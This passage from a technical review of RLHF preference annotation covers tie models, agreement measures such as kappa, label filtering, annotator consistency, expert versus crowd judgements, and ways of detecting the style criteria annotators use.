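P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

Swapping A and B gives the probability that annotators prefer B. Each formula has its own parameter ν, which controls how common ties are. Setting ν to 1 in Rao–Kupper or 0 in Davidson removes ties and leaves the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in Rao–Kupper and 1 in Davidson, so that two answers with equal scores tie half the time.

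Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. Davidson instead wanted ties to leave the odds between the two answers unchanged. If the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A wins three times as often as B, his formula predicts the same ratio among the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

Suppose A's score is 1 and B's is 0, so λ_A is about 2.718 and λ_B is 1. If ν is 3, the Rao–Kupper probability that an annotator prefers A is 2.718 / (2.718 + 3), or about 0.475. The probability for B is 1 / (1 + 3 × 2.718), or about 0.109, which leaves 0.415 for a tie.

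| Formula | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73% | not possible | 27% |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The Rao–Kupper row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Under that formula, A wins more than four times as often as B, compared with 2.7 times as often under the other two.

A threshold fits measurable pairs well, because annotators may not notice that one program is slightly faster. For a taste pair, if half the annotators strongly prefer sparse comments and half strongly prefer detailed ones, there will be hardly any ties, yet the two sides are even. With ν fixed as above, both formulas give answers with equal scores a 50% chance of a tie, so neither can describe this pair. The labels are still more informative than forced choices, because many ties suggest that annotators see no difference, while an even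 split with few ties suggests that they see one and disagree about which answer is better.

### How ties disappear from the data

Many projects offer a tie option but discourage annotators from using it. Watts and colleagues told theirs to choose "Both are equal" only if necessary, for example when they couldn't analyse the answers or when both were garbage. If both answers were good, annotators were to pick the better one. For two correct answers this is close to a forced choice, and a tie mostly means that both answers are bad. They also recorded a tie whenever three annotators gave three different labels, so some of their ties reflect disagreement. Bansal and colleagues showed their workers a tie option with the words "Use Sparingly" beside it.

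Such warnings have some justification. In the painting study, individual experts declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group. Some people evidently use ties to avoid a difficult decision. But a warning applies equally to careful annotators who have found no reason to prefer either answer.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from the HH-RLHF dataset of a label that should probably have been a tie. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they want. When other researchers trained ten reward models on the dataset, the average difference between the two answers' scores was 0.0027. The dataset still lists one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

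Liu and colleagues also calculate how the scores change when annotators who would have declared a tie have to pick an answer at random. In the Rao–Kupper example above, half of the ties go to each side, so A wins about 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices estimates the gap as 0.77, although the true gap is 1. Larger gaps shrink by a smaller proportion, with a true gap of 4 estimated as about 3.5. Forced choice therefore understates the small differences typical of correct answers by a larger proportion than the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

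When annotators can't see a difference but must still choose, random picks are fairly harmless. But if they tend to choose the longer program or the one with tidier comments, the reward model will learn that tendency. Marking these pairs as ties would keep it out of the data.

Deleting ties has the opposite effect in the Rao–Kupper example. If the developer drops the 42% of labels that are ties, A wins 81% of the rest, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of 1.47. The same opinions can therefore produce a gap of 0.77 or 1.47, depending on whether ties are replaced with random picks or deleted. If annotators follow Davidson's formula, deleting ties leaves the gap at 1, while random picks halve it to 0.5.

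Researchers still often delete ties and near-ties. Bansal and colleagues removed every "equal" label before training. Wang and colleagues didn't offer a tie option, but they removed the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero. For Llama 3, according to Chen and colleagues, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators had marked one answer as better or significantly better. That rule would remove every "slightly better" label from the NVIDIA data, and the NVIDIA guidelines allow that label only when the answers don't differ in correctness. A dataset built this way will contain few close pairs of correct answers.

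Chen and colleagues trained language models directly on preference pairs for translation and summarisation. Adding pairs of nearly equal quality, each with a nominal winner, made the models worse at the task. Labelling the same pairs as ties and using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula avoided this decline. The researchers identified the close pairs with automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formulas suit ties declared by people. It does suggest that developers can use such ties in training.

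### Marking every acceptable answer

Annotators can also mark each answer as acceptable or not, without comparing answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, used this format in Malaysia to find out what is lost when a developer keeps only the most popular answer. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 prompts, with three answers and three participants per prompt. They could accept any number of answers and gave a short reason for each decision. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority support, which would have been hidden if only the most popular answer had been kept.

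The 79% is less striking given that participants marked 625 of 963 answers, or 65%, as acceptable. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The result therefore follows from the participants' general leniency and doesn't show that they agreed on which answers were acceptable. When all three participants had to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had more than one such answer, compared with about 18% expected from random judgements.

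The study also measured whether people found answers acceptable, not whether the answers were correct. The prompts were about values, such as how to express solidarity with Gaza at work or whether private companies should use Malay. Chua and colleagues told participants that there was no single correct answer and that disagreement was expected. The study shows that people will readily accept several answers to a question of values when the format lets them, but it can't show how often two programs or two proofs are equally good.

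When both answers are correct, acceptability marks are more useful for checking the answers than for ranking them. A developer could ask annotators whether each booking program is acceptable, and then which is easier to change, with "slightly", "clearly" and "no real difference" as options and a separate button for "can't tell". If an annotator rejects a program that passed every test, the developer can look for a bug before counting the preference as one about style. An annotator who has just rejected a program is unlikely to prefer it, so the developer should analyse preferences separately for pairs in which the annotator accepted both programs.

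## Choosing annotators and measuring their agreement

Most projects report agreement between annotators as the main evidence that their labels are good. The level of agreement depends on how common each label is, which pairs the developer threw out and who did the labelling.

### From percentage agreement to kappa

Suppose two annotators each compare the same 100 pairs of correct programs and can choose A, B or a tie. The table shows how often each combination of choices occurs.

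| | Second: A | Second: tie | Second: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: A | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| First: tie | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| First: B | 4 | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 30 + 8 + 30 = 68 pairs, so their percentage agreement is 68%. Some of that is luck. Two people who chose A, a tie and B at these rates without reading anything would still match on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the annotators could have gained over chance:

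kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.50

By convention, a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.6 counts as moderate agreement. *PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that answer questions about scientific papers, treats values above 0.8 as near-perfect.

Plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between A and a tie as much as one between A and B. Weighted kappa usually sets the penalty at the square of the distance, so a one-step disagreement gets a penalty of 1 and a two-step disagreement gets 4. In the table, 24 pairs are one step apart and 8 are two steps apart, for a total penalty of 24 + 32 = 56. Chance would produce 32 of each, for a penalty of 160. Weighted kappa is 1 − 56/160 = 0.65. The same labels give 68% raw agreement, a plain kappa of 0.50 and a weighted kappa of 0.65, so one project's weighted kappa can't be meaningfully compared with another's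 plain kappa.

Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their labels are the same. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

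Randomising which answer appears on the left avoids this problem, because "left" and "right" then each make up about half the labels. With a forced choice, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which fits this formula.

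### A real preference behind low agreement

If every pair contains a short correct answer and a long one, and 55% of people prefer the short one, two random people both choose the short answer 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and both choose the long one 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time. They agree on 50.5% of pairs. If each answer is equally likely to be on the left, kappa is about 0.01.

With 10,000 independent labels, a 55% preference for one correct answer over another could be estimated to within one percentage point, and a reward model could learn it as a score gap of 0.2. Many developers would discard such labels as noise. If ten people supplied all 10,000 labels, however, the labels would not be independent, and the result would mostly describe those ten people.

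In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. The 516 general readers barely agreed about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.08. Yet as a group they clearly preferred the models' text, choosing it in about 57% of comparisons, as estimated from the study's odds ratio. When the models had been trained further on the author's complete works, general readers chose their text about 70% of the time, but kappa was still only 0.12.

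Kappa measures how well one person's label predicts another's. To check whether a pooled result would hold up, a developer needs split-half reliability, which compares the results from two random halves of the labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, found reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 for its two conditions, so its group-level preferences are highly repeatable regardless of how much individuals agree.

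A reward model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. In the length example, two people agree 50.5% of the time, but a model that always predicts the shorter answer matches 55% of labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. If the majority were the same size for every pair of research reports, 71.4% agreement would mean that about 83% of experts preferred the same report, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would match about 83% of individual labels. The study's model reached 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

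High agreement can be just as misleading. In the earlier example, annotators wrongly assume that the program with the tidier layout is faster. If 95% of them do so, two annotators agree 90.5% of the time and kappa is 0.81. But if layout is unrelated to speed, half of their labels are wrong.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had people and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, compare answers that the researchers had deliberately shortened or filled with mistakes. The models agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.51. Some of that agreement probably came from a shared bias toward longer answers, since both models ranked 100-word answers with about three minor factual errors above correct 50-word answers.

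### How filtering raises agreement

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall and 0.897 for code pairs. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filter described earlier, which dropped a pair if its three closest labels differed by more than two points.

In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering the labels raised measured agreement without any annotator changing a judgement. Wang and colleagues measured a weighted kappa of 0.489 on the raw labels. Keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

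Random labels would produce almost the same filtered figures. Suppose three annotators each pick one of the six labels from −3 to 3 at random (there is no zero). Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 pass the two-point filter, and the weighted kappa among those is 0.83. Excluding the combinations that average to about zero raises it to 0.86. The filter would remove 72% of pairs, which would be the warning sign, but with five annotators it would keep every pair and there would be no warning. At least three of the five labels would always fall on the same side of the scale, where they can't differ by more than two points.

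The raw kappa of 0.489 is far above zero, so NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing. A filtered kappa can't show this, and it is the only kind public for HelpSteer3-Preference. The table compares weighted kappas before and after filtering. Two of the figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used all the individual labels, including those that the usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

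| Labels | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | not published | 0.890 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| Students' comparisons (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, with preferences taken from ratings | 0.389 | – |
| MultiPref | 0.268 | – |

In the student study, the filter removed the 13% of pairs on which two students differed by at least three points on a five-point scale.

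Early projects usually reported agreement as a percentage. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's first datasets, it was about 63% to 73%, equivalent to a kappa of roughly 0.26 to 0.46 if both labels were equally common. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, found nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 random pairs. The formulas and tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but the unfiltered figures give little reason to think annotators now agree much more than they used to.

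Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the labels are spread. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels for general prompts cluster around "better", while those for prompts in other languages cluster near zero. Kappa is 0.896 for the general prompts and 0.857 for the other languages, but given the spread of the labels, these figures imply that annotators disagreed by about the same number of points in both groups. Pairs of correct answers tend to get "slightly better" labels, so they will usually have a lower kappa than pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, even if the annotators are equally careful.

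Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI, which recruited the annotators for the general prompts, may have trained them to give stronger judgements, which could explain part of the spread. They also say the prompts in other languages may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the models' answers.

Ties cause much of the remaining disagreement. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one person chose a tie and the other picked a side. On pairs where two people both picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. These annotators mostly disagreed about whether there was a difference worth reporting, and less often about which answer was better.

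### Asking the same person twice

In the example about length, perhaps 55% of people always prefer short answers and 45% always prefer long ones, or perhaps nobody has a firm view and everyone picks the short answer 55% of the time. In either case, two randomly chosen people agree on 50.5% of pairs on average. The cases can be distinguished only by having the same people label the same pairs again. People with firm tastes would repeat all of their choices, while people without them would repeat 50.5% on average. The share of choices that people repeat is called test–retest consistency.

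*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test in which ten participants compared the same chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better".

The second figure is further above chance than it looks. Participants chose "about the same" in 18% of the study's judgements, so random answers would have repeated the original choice only about 41% of the time. But the samples are small. A result of 17 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 75%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers still thought the slight preferences were too inconsistent and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. If other projects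 do the same, close pairs of correct answers will be missing from tests as well as from training data.

People may judge more consistently when they know the subject and care about the question. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had researchers judge pairs of literature-based answers again after at least two weeks, and they describe the researchers' choices as stable.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for unstable labels in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never thought about, then gave different ones a few months later. An annotator who has to label a pair may likewise make up a preference on the spot. The paper sorts responses into four types, which the table applies to the two booking programs from earlier, a dense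 loop (A) and a version with small functions (B).

| Type of response | How an annotator might come to choose B | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Sees no reason to prefer either program but has to choose | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Happens to notice B's clear function names, and might have chosen A after noticing its length | Improve the question and treat the label with caution |
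| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or skims the code | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Has a settled liking for small functions | Use the label for training |

The paper proposes four checks: repeating an item later, rewording the question, swapping the order of the answers, and seeing whether someone judges related items consistently. Labels based on a genuine preference should pass all four, but so should labels based on a consistent misunderstanding. If an annotator always takes "easier to change" to mean "shorter", their labels will pass every check and still measure the wrong quality. To find this out, the developer has to ask annotators how they understood the question.

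Ghafouri and colleagues tested these ideas on PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rated items on long numerical scales. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone had rated an identical prompt and answer more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

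These counts don't show how common each type is among all annotations, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by content. Non-attitudes are defined as responses to content that gives no basis for a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistency about a routine greeting ended up in that group.

In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, so inconsistent labels don't always cancel out. The scale may explain some of this result, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

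Neither dataset consists of comparisons between correct answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better. Labels on equivalent pairs are the most likely to be non-attitudes, because these pairs give annotators nothing to have an attitude about. Labels on taste pairs could reflect constructed or genuine preferences, and a developer can find out which only by collecting repeated labels.

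Order effects are also easiest to see when preferences are slight. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators marked the second answer as slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. For stronger preferences, the figures were about 23% and 22%. People who see little difference may favour whichever answer they read last. However, the second answers also had higher helpfulness ratings on average, so they may have been better. Showing some pairs in both orders would have shown which explanation was right.

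### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five ratings per answer, which the researchers converted into preferences. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divisive, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

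They then read samples of the divisive pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories within four classes: underspecified tasks, style, refusals, and errors. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | When both answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Remains if the standard allows both readings |
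| Style: length | 38% | 44% | Remains |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% | Remains |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Remains |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% | Remains |
| Refusals (four categories) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each | Mostly disappears |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Disappears, unless a check missed something |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Over 75% of the disagreements involved style or an underspecified task.

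The last column of the table is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't analyse correct answers separately. A refusal usually fails to meet the task's standard, so few pairs with refusals would qualify as both-correct. An underspecified prompt can have two correct answers if the standard accepts either interpretation. Limiting the pairs to correct answers doesn't remove disagreements over style. Disagreement on both-correct pairs should therefore mostly reflect differences in taste, above all about length.

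Annotators may disagree about answers that are all supposed to be correct because one notices a mistake that another misses or considers less serious. If they split sharply over two programs that passed all their tests, that is another reason to check the programs for bugs.

Identifying the causes is also partly a matter of judgement. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new examples from each dataset and reached kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They were also inferring other people's reasons from the answers. In the research-report study, agreement varied by topic as this account predicts, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation but only 0.348 for the arts.

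### Experts and crowd workers

Hiring experts is the obvious remedy for poor agreement. MultiPref could help test this, because each pair has two labels from ordinary crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). The kappa of 0.268 pools all four annotators, so it doesn't show whether the experts agreed more with each other than the crowd workers did.

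Wu and Aji compared crowd workers with experts, using 40 general questions and 12 kinds of answer that differed in length, factual errors and quality of English. Together, 377 crowd workers judged all 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts judged 200 of them. The two groups barely agreed more than chance would predict (kappa 0.08). The experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the questions' subjects.

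The researchers summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which can be converted into expected win rates. The table shows these rates for three comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct long answer against a long one with major errors | 59% choose the correct one | 83% |
| Correct short answer against a long one with major errors | 42% choose the correct one | 69% |
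| Correct long answer against a correct short one | 67% choose the long one | 68% |

The experts were much better at penalising errors, but when both answers were correct, the two groups had nearly identical preferences for length. This is some evidence that expertise improves judgements of correctness more than it changes preferences about length. However, the expert ratings rest on few comparisons, and the short answers, which had about half as many words, may have left out something useful.

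Experts and general readers differed sharply on literary style. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 28 expert readers with a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing. When the language models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts preferred the models' writing about 27% of the time, compared with about 57% for general readers. The experts also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 for quality. A developer who chose the group with higher agreement would pick the experts and end up with a model whose writing most general readers like less.

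The gap depended on which texts were compared. After the models were trained on each author's works, both groups preferred the models' writing, by 58% among experts and 70% among general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which seems to use overlapping data, found that this training cut the difference between the groups' majority verdicts on quality from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. Much of the original gap probably came from clichés and awkward phrasing that experts noticed and other readers did not mind. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that experts tend to give more weight to theme and expressive style, and lay readers to readability and rich language.

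Experts also apply different standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals. A small language model given only the proposal and a description of each criterion matched one expert's scores exactly 34% of the time, but another's only 2% of the time. This gap suggests that the experts used the scale very differently, though differences in the proposals may explain part of it.

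When the difference between two answers can be measured, a developer can find the best annotators by testing who can detect it. For example, if the question is which program uses less memory, candidates can label 50 pairs for which the developer has already measured memory use. Job titles are a weaker guide than such a test. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that their human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, but without a measurement, readers can't tell from such a figure whether the annotators or the experts were right in the other 30%.

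For taste pairs, the annotators should resemble the people who will use the model. Annotators for a beginners' coding assistant should include beginners, even if they agree with one another less than senior engineers would. If the budget covers 10,000 labels, one label on each of 10,000 pairs is better than five on each of 2,000 for estimating an overall preference, such as the 55% who like shorter answers. Finding out which pairs divide people takes many labels per pair, because three people can easily agree by chance. The Infinity-Chat dataset, for example, has 25 labels per item.

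## Finding which criteria annotators apply

High agreement suggests that annotators apply the same criteria, but it doesn't show which ones. To find out, a developer can read the reasons annotators give, measure which properties correlate with their choices, use software to search for properties nobody thought to measure, or edit a single property of an answer and see whether the choices change. The first three methods yield correlations at best. Editing can show that a property caused a choice, but only if someone thought to edit that property. Most of this research concerns style, such as length, layout, tone and wording.

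### The reasons annotators give

Wang and colleagues counted how many of the written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference contained at least one keyword for each of several criteria.

| Keywords about | General | Science | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 41.9% |
| Coherence and format | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
| Length and detail | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 21.7% |
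| Complexity | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 6.0% |

Keyword counts are a crude measure. "Both answers are correct, but the first is clearer" counts as a mention of correctness, and an annotator comparing two correct answers might well write that. "The first is easier to understand" also counts, because "understand" is on the correctness list. The 55.1% for code therefore doesn't mean that annotators chose by correctness in 55.1% of the code pairs. None of the keywords are about speed or memory, so the counts can't show how often programmers based a choice on either.

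The shares also depend on how much annotators wrote. Justifications averaged 228 characters for general prompts and 144 for other languages, and Wang and colleagues think this difference explains why every criterion is rarer in the last column. In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, justifications averaged 483 characters and 67.7% of them mentioned correctness. Comparing criteria within one type of task is therefore safer than comparing types of task.

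The reasons annotators wrote down may not be the reasons for their choices. The guidelines ranked the criteria and discouraged phrases like "I think that", so an annotator who liked short answers had to present this preference as a fact about the answer. The guidelines for code included a question about comments, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why code justifications mention length more often. Annotators may have given comments more weight, or they may only have known that comments were an acceptable reason. One way to check a stated reason is to remove the feature it names and see whether the annotator still makes the same choice.

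### Which measured properties go with a choice

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each language model a score. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the site can also add style to the formula:

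P(A wins) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one property: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ is a weight that the regression estimates along with the scores. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33.

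Suppose two models have equal scores, their answers have the same formatting, and the weight for length is 1. If one answer has 600 tokens and the other 200, z is 400/800 = 0.5, and the formula gives the longer answer a 62% chance of winning.

In the actual votes, length had the largest effect and formatting a smaller one. Once the formula included style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li and colleagues caution that length and quality may be correlated. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer, and it may also be better. The votes don't record whether either answer was correct, so part of the weight on length could reflect a preference for correct answers. A developer could avoid this problem by running the same regression only on pairs where both answers are correct, although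 the longer answer might still contain more useful detail.

Arena, which runs the site, later added emojis and tone as properties. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. A single weight for each property averages over requests that call for opposite things.

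Some influences on votes are not in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time, since a person may prefer an answer partly because it appeared sooner.

### Familiar wording in equally correct answers

One regression does hold correctness roughly equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Verbalized Sampling* to look for typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable wording. They suspected this bias helps explain why trained models give such similar answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality.

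To measure how typical an answer is, the researchers used a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no training on preferences. They took the average log-probability that the base model gives to each token of the answer. Predictable text has a higher average. They then assumed that the score behind people's judgements has this form:

score = true usefulness + α × typicality + noise

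If α is above zero, people favor the more typical of two equally useful answers.

The data came from HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and correctness rating, and found that typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

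Being one standard deviation more typical than its rival multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. If an answer has a 50% chance against an equally typical rival, this advantage raises its chance to about 59%. The paper also reports an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the change from being one standard deviation less typical than the rival to being one standard deviation more typical.

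This is the closest thing to direct evidence on both-correct pairs, but equal correctness ratings do not make both answers correct, because two equally wrong answers also qualify. This is easy to miss in later summaries. For example, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the answers as "matched on correctness". Another limitation is that the outcome was a difference between two ratings, not a direct choice between the answers.

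The bigger problem is that base models also assign low probability to garbled sentences and odd grammar, which people have good reason to mark down. The regression did not control for grammar, clarity or length, so it shows only that people reward something that accompanies predictable text, which may or may not be familiarity. A stronger test would keep only the pairs in which both answers have the top correctness rating and add controls for length and grammar.

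The researchers also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. They could not match these answers on correctness, and GPT-4 had labeled one of the datasets.

### Searching for unknown properties

A regression can only test the properties on its list, and somebody has to write the list. In *VibeCheck* (2024), Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues had a language model write it. The procedure compares two models and runs in rounds:

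1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes ways in which the models differ, such as formal versus friendly.
2. Two other language models judge which answer in each pair is friendlier. Each judges twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as no difference.
3. The software drops a property if the two judges' kappa is below 0.2, or if neither model shows the property consistently more than the other.
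4. One regression uses the remaining properties to predict which model wrote which answer, and another uses them to predict which answer people preferred.
5. GPT-4o looks for new properties in the pairs where the first regression was wrong.

The researchers applied this to Chatbot Arena votes comparing Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was funnier, gave more examples and used more typographic emphasis, while the other two commented more on ethics and their own limitations. These properties predicted which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer won the vote only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

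Noisy votes account for some of that gap, but the third step could also contribute. Suppose each model writes the clearer answer half the time. Clarity then doesn't distinguish the models, so the software drops it, even if annotators always vote for the clearer answer. The method is therefore better suited to describing models than annotators.

The paper's closest experiment to a comparison of correct answers used mathematics problems, on which Llama-405B tended to overexplain its reasoning compared with GPT-4o. However, the preferences came from two language models rather than people.

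In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for differences between answers, regardless of which model wrote them. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a list of 32 features. Only about four features were active for any one pair, which encourages each feature to capture something specific enough to name.

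For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was strong and then named it. A second language model checked the name against 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped features whose names didn't fit. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

Across seven datasets, people consistently preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. Most other preferences varied by dataset. Answers with flippant jokes, for example, were more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

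These averages don't show how annotators' tastes differ. In Community Alignment, annotators disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each answer a single score would learn to favor lists for everyone.

Correlations can mislead about which criteria annotators apply. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so annotators were probably penalising answers for going off topic.

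The researchers also compared the features with the reasons annotators wrote for 5,000 choices. In 60.4% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Written reasons therefore often refer to real differences between the answers. But an annotator can cite a real difference that had no influence on the choice.

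An analysis can't detect that annotators prefer a feature unless the answers they compare differ in that feature. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers designed to reflect different values, and these differed more in content. Similarly, if all the programs in a set of pairs where both are correct have similar comments, the labels can't show whether annotators care about comments.

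Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because they expected correctness to dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Correctness can't dominate when both answers are correct, so their method may be worth trying on such pairs. It would probably find differences in layout and explanation but miss differences in speed, which embeddings are also unlikely to capture.

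Alternatively, a language model can summarise the labels as written principles, as in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025). Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

### Where people and model judges differ

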